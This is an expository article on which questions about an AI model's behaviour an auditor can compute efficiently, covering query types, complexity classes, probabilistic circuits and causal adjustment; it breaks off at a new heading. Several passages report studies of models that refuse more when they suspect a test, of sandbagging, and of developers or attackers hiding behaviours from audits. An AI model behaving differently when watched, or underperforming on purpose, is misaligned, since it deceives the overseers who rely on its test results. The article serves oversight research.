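# Which questions about an AI model's behaviour can be computed

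## What is a question about a model's behaviour, and when is it tractable?

An auditor who wants to know what an AI model will do can study its internals to try to understand the mechanism, or ask precise questions about its behaviour and compute the answers. For example, the auditor might ask how probable a harmful reply is to a certain kind of request, or whether any input triggers a given behaviour. A *query* is a question stated precisely enough to compute, and the *subject model* is the model it concerns. Some queries are quick to answer for every model of a given kind. For others, every known method takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of input features. Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they require, provides the terms for distinguishing them.

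Van den Broeck and Choi (2023), in *Logic & Probabilistic Circuits*, call a class of queries *tractable* on a family of models if an algorithm can compute every query in the class exactly, on every model in the family, in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. Polynomial growth is growth like a fixed power of the size n, such as n² or n³, rather than like 2ⁿ. Tractability is a property of the queries and the models together, not of either alone.

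### From an audit question to a formula

Safety evaluators ask how often a model refuses when it thinks it is being tested. If a model turns down harmful requests mainly when it suspects a test, its test results overstate its safety. The question is clear enough to discuss but too vague to compute, because it doesn't specify what counts as a refusal, what counts as thinking, or which requests the rate should cover.

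Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, settle most of this. A reasoning model receives a prompt p, writes a chain of thought c (its working, in words) and then a final answer y. Because it writes one token at a time, a token being a word or piece of a word, the probability of the whole transcript is a product of token probabilities. A second language model reads c and records whether it voices a suspicion of a test; call that T = 1. Another judge model records whether the reply refuses; call that R = 1. The auditor still has to supply an input distribution D, which gives each prompt its weight. The question then becomes

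P(R = 1 ∣ T = 1) = [ Σ D(p) · P(c, y ∣ p) · T · R ] ÷ [ Σ D(p) · P(c, y ∣ p) · T ]

with both sums running over all prompts, chains of thought and answers.

Every choice in the formula changes the result, including how an auditor defines T, the condition that the model thinks it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview by the policy institute IAPS, reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed any awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. An auditor who counts only the cases where the model says it is being tested is therefore asking about a small and possibly unusual slice of its behaviour. The auditor could instead define T as an internal state and train a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads the model's activations, to detect it. This introduces errors into T itself,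 since the probe that Feng and colleagues built for the model QwQ-32B scored 0.814 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of test texts from deployment texts.

The input distribution matters just as much. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) reports 500 responses from the model Qwen3-32B to each of 55 prompts from a set of harmful requests, sorted by what the chain of thought contained. Qwen refused in 34.7% of the responses that voiced no awareness of being tested, 42.6% of those that took the exchange for a test of its abilities, and 79.8% of those that took it for a test of its safety. The rate across all responses that voiced any kind of awareness was about 62%. In these awareness figures, prompts that provoke more awareness count for more. When each prompt counts equally, the safety-test figure drops to 73.6% and the no-awareness figure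 rises to 38.8%. Both sets of figures are correct, but they weight the prompts differently. All of them apply to 55 prompts that the researchers picked because they elicited the most awareness, a selection very unlike the mix of requests that ordinary users send.

The formula also leaves out cause, because a conditional probability measures how often refusal accompanies awareness but not what would happen without the awareness. When Feng and colleagues suppressed the neurons most tied to voiced awareness in QwQ-32B, refusals fell even in responses that voiced no awareness, and the awareness text accounted for only 4–10% of the fall. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which voiced awareness had little effect on behaviour, and the post *models may behave worse when eval aware* questions the usual assumption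 that awareness makes a model behave better. To find the causal effect, an auditor also has to run the query on an altered copy of the subject model and compare the results.

### A catalogue of queries

Most audit questions take one of a few forms or combine several. In the table, x is an input and y is an output. The auditor takes e as given, asks about q, and is not interested in the remaining variables h. S is a stated set of inputs, and B(x) = 1 means that the model shows the behaviour on input x.

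| Query | Formula | Audit example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a full transcript | P(y ∣ x) = ∏ₖ P(yₖ ∣ x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) | How likely was the model to write exactly this logged reply? |
| Marginal probability | P(e) = Σₕ P(e, h) | How likely is a refusal, whatever reasoning comes before it? |
| Conditional probability | P(q ∣ e) = P(q, e) ÷ P(e) | How likely is a refusal, given that the reasoning mentions a test? |
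| Most likely case (MAP) | the q that maximises P(q ∣ e), where q and e cover all variables | What is the single most probable full response to this prompt? |
| Marginal MAP | the q that maximises Σₕ P(q, h ∣ e) | Which final answer is most probable, summed over all chains of thought? |
| Existence question | Is there an x in S with B(x) = 1? | Does any prompt of up to 200 tokens make the model reveal a stored password? |
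| Count or share | the number of x in S with B(x) = 1, or that number ÷ the size of S | What share of all possible loan applications from this postcode does the model reject? |
| Equivalence | Is M₁(x) = M₂(x) for every x in S? | Does the compressed model that users get match the one the auditor tested? |

Computing the probability of a full transcript under a language model takes little computation, just one multiplication per token. Not every generator allows this. Van den Broeck and Choi point out that generative adversarial networks, a family of image generators, produce samples but have no explicit formula for a sample's probability.

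Computing a marginal requires a sum, which can have a huge number of terms. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) expresses such a query as a set of token sequences and computes the exact answer by adding up their probabilities. For GPT-2, an early language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, computing the distribution of the next token takes one step. Computing the distribution of the token three places ahead requires a sum over 50,257² intermediate paths, about 2.5 billion, and each further place multiplies the work by 50,257. Conditionals add no new difficulty, since a conditional is a ratio of two marginals.

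The most likely case and marginal MAP are similar questions, but they can have different answers. Suppose a model complies with a request in one transcript of probability 0.3 and refuses in seven differently worded transcripts of probability 0.1 each. The most likely case is compliance. Marginal MAP sums over the wordings before comparing the two behaviours, so its answer is refusal, with probability 0.7. An auditor who took the model's single most probable response as typical would wrongly conclude that the model usually complies.

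Existence, counting and equivalence questions suit models that give one fixed output for each input, such as a classifier or a language model that always picks its top token. Counting also answers the other two, because an input of a given kind exists if the count of such inputs is above zero, and two models are equivalent if the count of inputs on which they disagree is zero. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, note that counting the inputs a model accepts, with some features fixed, amounts to finding the probability of acceptance when the other features are uniformly random. Wang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits*, show that a large class of queries, including marginal MAP, breaks down into three basic operations: aggregating over a variable, multiplying, and applying a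 function to each value.

Vaguer questions take more work to make precise enough to compute. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* turns "does the model sandbag?", meaning underperform on purpose, into a comparison of judged answer quality with and without a label announcing a safety test. A gap of more than 1.5 points on a ten-point scale counts as a yes. The paper also conjectures that every well-defined oversight question reduces to probabilistic inference over programs of this kind. A computed answer applies only to the formal query, and people must judge how well that query, including its threshold, captures the original concern.

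### Complexity classes and reductions

Complexity theorists group problems by the resources that the best possible algorithm would need. Six classes come up again and again in results about AI models:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers come with short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is SAT: given a logical formula, can some assignment of true and false to its variables make it true? Finding such an assignment may mean searching through 2ⁿ candidates, but checking one is quick.
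- coNP is the mirror image, with short evidence for "no". Is a formula true under every assignment? A single assignment that falsifies it settles the matter.
- #P contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many assignments make a formula true.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Strategy games are typical: is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on to a win? A question about a long conversation can have the same shape, for instance whether an attacker has a line of questioning that extracts a secret whatever the model answers along the way.
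- EXPSPACE allows memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

P lies inside both NP and coNP, these lie inside PSPACE, and PSPACE lies inside EXPSPACE. Theorists have proved that EXPSPACE is strictly larger than PSPACE, but they have proved little about whether the other containments are strict. Most expect that P differs from NP, though nobody has proved it, and almost every claim that a query is intractable assumes that it does.

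Nobody has been able to prove that SAT has no fast algorithm, so hardness results compare problems with each other, using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast procedure that rewrites every instance of A as an instance of B with the same answer. Anyone with a fast algorithm for B could then solve A quickly by rewriting the instance and running that algorithm, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved in the early 1970s that SAT is NP-complete. Reductions can be chained, so reducing SAT to a new problem is enough to show that the new problem is NP-hard.

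A logical formula can be quickly converted into a neural network that takes a 0 or 1 for each variable and outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. The network is not much bigger than the formula. Some input makes the network output 1 exactly when the formula can be true, so a fast general method for answering existence questions about networks would also solve SAT quickly. Counting the inputs that the network accepts means counting the assignments that satisfy the formula, which is #P-complete. Checking whether the network is equivalent to one that always outputs 0 means checking whether the formula is never true, which is coNP-complete.

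### Hard for the class, perhaps easy for the model

The networks in that argument encode logic puzzles, and nobody would train one for a practical task such as answering customers. If P differs from NP, a hardness result rules out a fast algorithm that handles every network in the class, but it does not identify a particular model that is hard to analyse. Hardness in this sense does not apply to a single fixed model, because an existence question about that model has a yes-or-no answer and a program that prints the right one runs instantly, although we may not know which program that is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains, complexity is defined for infinite families of instances and is usually measured by the slowest instance of each size.

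NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many instances can be much easier. SAT was the first problem shown to be NP-complete, yet algorithms solve large subclasses of the instances people care about in polynomial time. Polynomial time doesn't guarantee that an algorithm is practical either, since one that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ · n steps will never finish. An auditor facing an NP-hard question should therefore ask what is special about the model at hand instead of waiting for a method that works on every model.

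The worst case should be taken at face value only when a developer, or an attacker who has tampered with the training, wants to hide a behaviour. The subject model is then no longer an arbitrary member of its class, and the auditor may well face a hard instance. A tractability result still applies, because it covers every model in the class, including those built to be hard to analyse.

### How wrong may the answer be?

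An auditor usually doesn't need an exact probability. An estimate with additive error ε is within ε of the true probability p, and one with relative error ε is within ε · p. The difference matters little for common behaviours but a lot for rare ones. If a model leaks private data once in a million conversations, an estimate of zero is correct to within an additive error of 0.001 but is of no use to the auditor. An estimate with 10% relative error must be between 0.9 and 1.1 leaks per million conversations.

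Estimating p with guaranteed relative error is at least as hard as deciding whether the behaviour can occur at all, because any estimate within, say, 50% of p is zero when p is zero and positive when p is positive. Van den Broeck and Choi give matching results for probabilistic graphical models, which represent the dependencies among n variables as a graph. Computing exact marginals in these models is #P-hard, and approximating them remains NP-hard even when the permitted relative error is close to 2ⁿ.

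Randomised methods guarantee only that the error stays within ε except with some small probability δ. For example, Zhuang and Aranguri report a 34.7% refusal rate from 17,889 responses, which has a margin of error of 0.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. The number of samples required depends on ε and δ and not on the size of the model, so sampling still works on models that nobody can analyse. Conditional questions need more samples because only the transcripts that meet the condition can be used. If a model voices awareness in 2.3% of interactions, a thousand transcripts contain about 23 in which it does, and any estimate of how often it refuses in those cases must come from those 23.

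A query's probability can also be bounded from below. Beam search, as adapted by Boyd and colleagues, collects the most likely sequences that satisfy the query and adds up their probabilities. The true probability is at least this total, so the method can show that a behaviour is common but not that it is rare.

### What the auditor can see

An outside evaluator can often only send prompts and read the replies. That is enough to estimate marginals and conditionals, and sometimes to find by chance an input that triggers the behaviour.

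With token probabilities, we can also compute the exact probability of any given transcript and sample more efficiently. Boyd and colleagues restrict the model at each token to sequences that satisfy the query, then use the token probabilities to correct the estimate for that restriction. When they estimated how soon a GPT-2 sentence would end, this method reduced the variance sixfold compared with plain sampling using the same amount of compute.

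The remaining questions require access to the weights. The toolkit in Transluce's proposal includes functions that read the activations, overwrite them, and fine-tune the model on new data. Only with this access can a tester measure whether a model recognises a test without saying so. The weights also allow a program to analyse a whole region of inputs at once instead of running them one by one. ARC, an alignment research organisation, wants to go further and build estimators that use the weights to estimate an average property of the model's behaviour without drawing any input-output samples.

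Full access to a network does not make the hard queries tractable. The hardness results for networks hold even when the auditor has every weight, because they concern the computation needed to work out what the weights imply.

### Why "yes" is easier to trust than "no"

Suppose an auditor asks whether any prompt of up to 200 tokens makes a model reveal a password. If the auditor answers "yes" and supplies such a prompt, anyone can check the answer by running it, however the prompt was found. A million failed attempts would not establish a "no", because a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's allows 50,257²⁰⁰ prompts of exactly 200 tokens.

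This is an informal version of the difference between NP and coNP. If every "no" to SAT also came with short evidence that a computer could check quickly, the two classes would be equal, and most theorists believe they are not. A trustworthy "no" therefore has to come from a method that accounts for every input in the set. People who accept the answer must either trust the method or check a proof it produces, which may be extremely long. If the method can only sample the model's behaviour, it has to try every input, because any untried prompt could be the exception.

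When a model's replies are random, a "yes" can be hard to verify exactly. For example, the evidence for a "yes" to "Is there a prompt that the model refuses less than 1% of the time?" is a prompt, but checking it exactly means computing the marginal probability of a refusal, which may be intractable. Usually the auditor can sample a few thousand replies to that prompt and be nearly certain, so the prompt is still strong evidence, though subject to sampling error.

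### Question, model class and kind of answer

Barceló and colleagues analysed the same queries for several classes of yes-or-no classifier. Two of those queries are in the catalogue, an existence question about the neighbourhood of an input and a count. The decision diagrams in the table generalise decision trees, and no path in them tests the same feature twice. A perceptron adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. A ReLU network stacks layers of such sums, and each unit before the last layer outputs the larger of zero and its sum.

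| Query | Decision diagram | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features flip the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| How many inputs with these features fixed does the model accept? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The perceptron column shows that even a very simple model can have an intractable query. To find the smallest change that flips a decision, the auditor ranks the features by how far each would move the total and changes the most influential first. Ranking doesn't help with counting the accepted inputs, which requires counting the combinations of weights that clear the threshold. Naive Bayes models, among the simplest in statistics, are similar. Van den Broeck and Choi list marginals as linear-time for tree-shaped models, which include naive Bayes, and marginal MAP as NP-hard even there. A query that is hard in general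 can also be tractable for a particular class of model. Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models*, note that finding the most likely case is NP-hard in general but tractable for certain probabilistic circuits, which are distributions written as graphs of sums and products.

Whether a question is tractable also depends on the kind of answer required. Counting a perceptron's accepted inputs exactly is #P-complete, but an auditor can estimate their share to within a percentage point, with high probability, by filling in the free features at random tens of thousands of times, which takes seconds. The same is true of the question about refusals under suspected testing. For Qwen3-32B, the exact figure is a sum over every chain of thought the model could write, which no one will ever add up directly. About 27,500 sampled responses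 gave a usable estimate for 55 prompts, but they cannot show that no other prompt would make the model comply every time. We can say whether a behaviour can be computed only after specifying the question, the class of model and the kind of answer needed.

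## Which questions are easy when the model is a probabilistic circuit?

Researchers designed probabilistic circuits so that exact answers would take little computation. A circuit represents a probability distribution as a graph of additions and multiplications, and the shape of the graph determines which queries are tractable. Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck proposed the framework in *Probabilistic Circuits* (2020) to unify many tractable models that researchers had developed separately. Hidden Markov models, mixtures of Gaussians and naive Bayes models are all special cases, so results about circuits apply to them too.

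### Input, product and sum nodes

A circuit has three kinds of node:

- An input node holds a simple distribution, usually over one variable, such as a 5% chance of refusal.
- A product node multiplies the values of the nodes that feed into it, which amounts to treating them as independent.
- A sum node takes a weighted average of the nodes that feed into it, which makes it a mixture.

The scope of a node is the set of variables its value depends on. A program finds the probability of a full assignment by evaluating the input nodes and then working through the graph to the final node, the root. It uses each edge once, so the time is linear in the circuit's size, meaning its number of edges.

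Suppose an auditor fits a small circuit to logs of a model's behaviour. Its two yes-or-no variables are whether the prompt contains a cue that suggests a test and whether the model refuses. The circuit mixes two components.

| Component | Weight | P(test cue) | P(refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Each component is a product node with two input nodes, and the root is a sum node, so the circuit has six edges. The probability that a prompt contains a cue and the model refuses it is 0.8 · 0.1 · 0.05 + 0.2 · 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.112.

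Practical circuits have many layers, and one node can feed several others. This sharing lets a moderately sized graph represent a mixture with exponentially many components. *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations* (Vergari, Choi and colleagues, 2021) notes that existing methods can learn circuits with millions of parameters from data.

### Four properties of the graph

A circuit is *smooth* if all the nodes that feed a given sum node have the same scope. The refusal circuit is smooth because both components cover the cue and the refusal. A circuit is not smooth if one of its sum nodes averages an input about the cue alone with an input about the refusal alone.

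*Decomposability* requires that the inputs to each product node have no variable in common. The refusal circuit meets this condition because each component multiplies one input about the cue by one about the refusal. A product of two inputs that both concern the refusal would violate the condition.

A circuit is *deterministic* if, for every full assignment, at most one input to each sum node is nonzero. The refusal circuit is not deterministic, because both of its components give nonzero probability to every combination of cue and refusal. A sum node has this property if it branches on the cue, so that one input is nonzero only when the cue is present and the other only when it is absent.

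Two smooth and decomposable circuits are *compatible* if their product nodes over the same variables split those variables in the same way, after reordering the factors if necessary. If the example also includes the length of the reply as a third variable, two circuits that both separate the cue from refusal and length are compatible, even if their weights and numbers of components differ. They are incompatible if one separates the cue and mixes over refusal and length together, while the other separates the length and mixes over cue and refusal together. A circuit that is compatible with itself is called structured-decomposable. A product of fully independent variables is compatible with every smooth and decomposable circuit, because its factors can go in any order.

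### Marginals in one pass, conditionals in two

With 100 yes-or-no variables to ignore, the sum that defines a marginal has 2¹⁰⁰ terms. Smoothness and decomposability let a program push the addition down through the graph to the input nodes, where it is trivial:

1. At a sum node, the total of a weighted average is the weighted average of the totals: Σₕ [w₁ · f₁(h) + w₂ · f₂(h)] = w₁ · Σₕ f₁(h) + w₂ · Σₕ f₂(h). Smoothness guarantees that both totals run over the same variables.
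2. At a product node, the two factors share no variable, so the total of f(a) · g(b) over all pairs (a, b) is the total of f times the total of g.
3. At an input node for an ignored variable, the probabilities of all the values add up to 1, so the program replaces the node's value with 1.

The auditor can therefore compute a marginal by evaluating the circuit with a 1 at every input node whose variable they want to ignore. This still uses each edge once. A conditional is a ratio of two marginals, so it takes two evaluations.

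| Query | Component A | Component B | Root: 0.8 · A + 0.2 · B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(refusal) | 1 · 0.05 = 0.05 | 1 · 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.16 |
| P(cue) | 0.1 · 1 = 0.1 | 0.9 · 1 = 0.9 | 0.26 |
| P(refusal, cue) | 0.1 · 0.05 = 0.005 | 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.112 |
| P(no cue) | 0.9 · 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 · 1 = 0.1 | 0.74 |
| P(refusal, no cue) | 0.9 · 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.1 · 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.048 |

The model refuses 16% of all prompts. Given a cue, the probability of refusal is 0.112 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.43. Without a cue it is 0.048 ÷ 0.74, or about 0.065. Refusals are more than six times as likely when there is a cue, even though the cue makes no difference within either component. The association arises because cues and refusals are both common in component B.

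The same pass gives the wrong total on circuits that lack either property. For example, a sum node might put a weight of 0.5 on each of two inputs, one equal to 1 when there is a cue and the other equal to 1 when the model refuses. This circuit is not smooth. Its values over the four combinations are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 2, but the pass sets both inputs to 1 and returns 1. A product of two inputs that are both about refusal, with probabilities 0.05 and 0.6, is not decomposable. Its true total is 0.05 · 0.6 + 0.95 · 0.4 = 0.41, but the pass again returns 1.

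A decomposable circuit with discrete variables is easy to make smooth. The program multiplies each branch that lacks a variable by a node that equals 1 for every value of that variable, and the circuit grows at most quadratically. There is no efficient way, in general, to make a circuit decomposable. Conversely, Choi and colleagues prove that the graph must be smooth and decomposable if the pass gives every marginal correctly for every choice of weights and input distributions.

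That theorem covers only this algorithm, and some models have tractable marginals for other reasons. Determinantal point processes, a popular example, rely on determinants. According to *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (2025), the only known polynomial-size circuits for the determinant violate multilinearity, a restriction closely related to decomposability.

### Why the most likely case also needs determinism

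The obvious algorithm for finding the most likely case repeats the marginal pass but takes the largest weighted input at each sum node instead of adding the inputs. It also replaces each input distribution with its highest value, unless the auditor has fixed the distribution's variable.

On some circuits this algorithm picks the wrong outcome. Suppose a sum node mixes three components. One has weight 0.4 and always produces outcome a, and the other two have weight 0.3 each and always produce outcome b. The auditor wants the most likely outcome, which is b, with probability 0.6. The algorithm picks a because it selects the largest weighted input, which comes from the most likely single component.

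In a deterministic circuit, at most one input to each sum node is nonzero for any given case, so the sum of the inputs equals their maximum and the algorithm computes the right probability. A second pass, from the root back to the circuit's inputs, then recovers the case itself by following the largest input at each sum node. In the example, merging the two components that produce b into one of weight 0.6 makes the sum node deterministic.

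The refusal circuit also has a deterministic version, which branches on the cue. The branch with a cue has weight 0.26 and a refusal probability of about 0.43, and the branch without one has weight 0.74 and a refusal probability of about 0.065. On this version, the maximising pass correctly identifies no cue and no refusal as the most likely case, with probability 0.692. On the original mixture, it finds the same case but gives a probability of 0.684 because it leaves out component B's contribution. Converting the circuit was easy with two variables, but under standard assumptions, some distributions have a small circuit for marginals and no small deterministic one.

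*On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits* (2017) explains why a better algorithm is unlikely to remove the need for determinism. Summing variables out of a smooth and decomposable circuit leaves another smooth and decomposable circuit. If a fast algorithm could find the most likely case on all such circuits, we could also solve marginal MAP on them quickly by summing out the unwanted variables and using the algorithm to maximise over the rest. Marginal MAP is NP-hard on these circuits, so the fast algorithm would imply that P equals NP.

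The mixtures above show that a circuit with easy marginals can have a hard most likely case, even though marginals are the harder query in general. The reverse can also happen. Choi and colleagues construct a deterministic circuit of linear size whose most likely case can be found in one pass but whose marginals are #P-hard to compute. The circuit satisfies *consistency*, a weaker condition than decomposability that is enough for maximising but not for summing.

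### Marginal MAP remains hard

On a smooth, decomposable and deterministic circuit, summing and maximising are both easy. Marginal MAP involves summing first and then maximising, and the summing can destroy the determinism that maximising depends on.

In the example with outcomes a and b, if we add a variable that records which of the three components produced the outcome, the circuit is deterministic over the component and outcome together. The maximising pass then correctly finds that the most likely case is the first component with outcome a, at 0.4. If we then sum out the component, two branches again produce b, so the circuit is no longer deterministic and the maximising pass wrongly picks a.

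An auditor can compare two outcomes by computing both marginals. With n yes-or-no variables to maximise over, there are 2ⁿ marginals to compare, and marginal MAP has no general shortcut even for naive Bayes models. A naive Bayes model has one class variable and a set of features that are independent within each class. Its circuit has one branch per class and is smooth, decomposable, deterministic and small. One pass through the circuit finds the most likely class and features together, but finding the most likely features with the class summed out, which is marginal MAP, is NP-hard.

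A stronger property makes marginal MAP easy for one chosen set of variables Q. A circuit is *marginal deterministic* with respect to Q if, at every sum node whose scope includes a variable in Q, fixing the variables in Q leaves at most one nonzero input. In a single pass, the program then takes maxima at those sum nodes and sums at the others. An auditor who always asks about the same behaviours can build a circuit for them, but a question about a different set of behaviours may be hard on that circuit. Requiring the property for every Q is too restrictive, because Choi and colleagues show that such a circuit can give positive probability to every assignment only if all its variables are independent.

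Many practical instances of marginal MAP can still be solved. *Solving Marginal MAP Exactly by Probabilistic Circuit Transformations* (Choi, Friedman and Van den Broeck, 2021) presents an exact solver that reshapes the circuit for each question. For each edge, the solver computes an upper bound on the probability of any answer that uses the edge. If the bound is no higher than the probability of an answer it has already found, it deletes the edge. It then splits the circuit on one of the query variables, which at most doubles the circuit's size, and repeats. After it has split on every query variable, the circuit is marginal deterministic and one pass gives the answer. In the paper's small worked example, a single round of deletions is enough.

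They tested the solver on circuits learned from 20 standard datasets with 16 to 1,556 variables, and allowed one hour per question. The better of its two versions solved 386 of 400 questions, while an earlier search-based solver solved 229. More than half of the 14 failures came from one dataset. Without the deletions the circuit could grow exponentially, but in the run they examined closely, the deletions left it smaller than it began. An auditor with a circuit of this size therefore has good reason to try marginal MAP, but the solver may not finish.

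### Comparing two circuits and other compound queries

Suppose a developer updates a model, and both versions have circuits. An auditor wants to know how far the new distribution p has moved from the tested distribution q. A standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(x) · log(p(x) ÷ q(x)), which is zero when the two are identical. Vergari and colleagues derive conditions for such queries by breaking them into simple operations on circuits: sums, products, powers, quotients, logarithms and exponentials. For each operation they establish which properties the input circuits need and which properties the output circuit will have. They then work backwards from the last step. For the divergence this goes as follows:

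1. The last step adds up p · log(p ÷ q) over all x, so this expression must be available as a smooth and decomposable circuit.
2. The product of two circuits can take that form efficiently if they are compatible, so p must be compatible with log(p ÷ q).
3. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, but the logarithm of a sum does not break up in general. It does if only one term is nonzero, so p ÷ q must be deterministic.
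4. The quotient p ÷ q is deterministic, and compatible with p, if p and q are both deterministic and compatible with each other.

The divergence is therefore tractable for two compatible, deterministic circuits. Multiplying the circuits takes most of the time. At product nodes the algorithm multiplies matching factors, and at sum nodes it multiplies every term of one sum by every term of the other. It may have to visit every pair of nodes, so the time grows with the product of the two circuits' sizes. Two circuits with 100,000 edges each would take about 10 billion steps, which is feasible.

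Without determinism, the divergence is #P-hard to compute. Mixtures such as the refusal circuit usually lack determinism, but an auditor can sometimes use another measure. The squared difference, Σ (p(x) − q(x))², requires only compatibility, because expanding the square leaves three products to sum and no logarithm. But squaring makes small probabilities negligible, so the squared difference barely changes if the probability of leaking private data rises from one in a million to one in a thousand.

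Entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, can likewise be computed in linear time on a smooth, decomposable and deterministic circuit. Vergari and colleagues prove that computing it is coNP-hard without determinism. They also show that their list of operations is short because powers, logarithms and exponentials are the only continuous functions, apart from linear ones, that break up over sums or over products in the required way.

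Some of these results also apply to subject models that are not distributions. An ensemble of decision trees that adds up the scores of its trees can be written as a circuit that is compatible with every smooth and decomposable circuit. If the subject model is such an ensemble and an auditor has a smooth and decomposable circuit for the input distribution, such as the population of loan applicants, the auditor can compute the ensemble's average score over that population exactly.

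### One algorithm with different kinds of addition

The marginal pass and the maximising pass differ only in what happens at a sum node. Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues generalise this by allowing a circuit to use any *semiring*, a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow the usual rules, including the rule for expanding brackets. On the same circuit structure, ordinary addition gives marginals, and replacing it with the maximum gives a most likely case. Replacing addition with "or" and multiplication with "and" answers an existence question. The pass takes linear time in each of these settings if the circuit is smooth and decomposable in its own semiring.

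Queries become difficult when they switch from one semiring to another. Marginal MAP, for example, sums over some variables and then maximizes over the rest. The switch is valid inside a circuit only if switching before or after each sum node gives the same result. This is guaranteed if the circuit is deterministic in the variables being maximized over.

This analysis exposed an error in earlier work, which had proposed a different condition for two-stage queries, based on the order in which variables appear in the circuit. Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues give the counterexample "(X and Y) or (X and not Y)". The query is to find the largest number of values of Y that satisfy the formula for any single value of X. When X is true, both values of Y work, so the answer is 2, but the earlier algorithm returns 1. They prove that the general problem is #P-hard under the earlier condition, and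 that adding marginal determinism with respect to X makes it solvable in linear time.

### Causal adjustment

To learn whether a test cue causes refusals, an auditor can intervene on the model. If the auditor has recorded every common cause of the cue and the refusal, there is also a formula that requires only the observed distribution. It is known as backdoor adjustment:

P(y ∣ do(x)) = Σ_z P(z) · P(y ∣ x, z)

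Here do(x) means setting x by intervention, and z stands for the common causes. In the refusal example, suppose that component A consists of ordinary requests and component B of harmful ones, and that the logs record which is which. If the type of request is the only common cause, the probability of refusal is 0.8 · 0.05 + 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.16 whether the cue is added or removed. The cue therefore has no effect, although the conditional probabilities of refusal were 0.43 with the cue and 0.065 without it. The circuit computes the effect exactly under this assumption, but its calculations don't show whether the auditor has recorded every common cause.

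*Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) gave the first polynomial-time algorithms for such queries on probabilistic circuits. Backdoor adjustment took time quadratic in the size of the circuit, and a related formula, frontdoor adjustment, took cubic time. Frontdoor adjustment is useful when common causes are missing from the data but the effect passes entirely through a variable the auditor has recorded.

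Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues reduced backdoor adjustment to linear time for circuits that are also marginal deterministic with respect to z, and frontdoor adjustment to quadratic time with no extra condition. Their algorithms are faster because they multiply circuits whose branches already match, so each node is multiplied only with its counterpart instead of with every node in the other circuit. For a circuit with 100,000 edges, the number of steps falls from roughly 10¹⁰ to 10⁵ for backdoor adjustment and from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁰ for frontdoor adjustment, which makes the frontdoor query practical on circuits where it wasn't before. The refusal circuit with recorded request types qualifies for the linear backdoor algorithm because its root branches on the type.

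### Properties and costs

In the table, "linear" and "quadratic" mean linear and quadratic in the size of the circuit. The listed properties are sufficient for the stated complexity, and the last column gives hardness results for circuits that lack one of them.

| Query | Required properties | Cost | If a property is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full assignment | none, if the total probability is 1 | linear | |
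| Marginal, mean or variance | smooth, decomposable | linear | #P-hard without decomposability |
| Conditional | smooth, decomposable | linear, two passes | #P-hard without decomposability |
| Most likely case | decomposable, deterministic | linear | NP-hard without determinism |
| Marginal MAP over a chosen set Q | smooth, decomposable, marginal deterministic for Q | linear | NP-hard without marginal determinism |
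| Entropy | smooth, decomposable, deterministic | linear | coNP-hard without determinism |
| Squared difference between two circuits | compatible | quadratic | #P-hard without compatibility |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | compatible, both deterministic | product of the two sizes | #P-hard without determinism |
| Backdoor adjustment for x with common causes z | structured-decomposable, marginal deterministic for x and z together | quadratic | |
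| Backdoor adjustment, faster version | smooth, decomposable, marginal deterministic for z and for x and z together | linear | |
| Frontdoor adjustment for x through z | structured-decomposable, marginal deterministic for x and for x and z together | quadratic | |

Anyone who builds a circuit for auditing should choose its properties before fitting it, because imposing marginal determinism on an existing circuit is intractable in general. Wang and Kwiatkowska propose an architecture, MDNets, that builds in a chosen pattern of marginal determinism. They also prove that stricter patterns make more queries tractable but leave fewer circuits to choose from, so the circuit may fit the data less well. Some combinations of properties force the circuit to give some assignments zero probability, which is a serious defect in a model of rare behaviour.

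All these guarantees concern the distribution that the circuit represents. If an auditor trains a circuit to imitate a language model, the circuit's exact answers describe the language model only as accurately as the circuit imitates it. Some distributions cannot be represented by any small circuit.

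## Can a circuit answer for a language model it was trained to imitate?

No general shortcut is known for adding up a language model's probabilities over every possible reply. An auditor can instead try sampling a large amount of text from the model, fitting a probabilistic circuit to the samples, and querying the circuit. Van den Broeck (2026), in *Weighted Model Counting Problems in the Context of LLMs*, calls such a circuit a "tractable digital twin". How well its answers describe the language model depends on how closely the circuit imitates the model and on how rare the events in the query are.

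### Fitting a hidden Markov model

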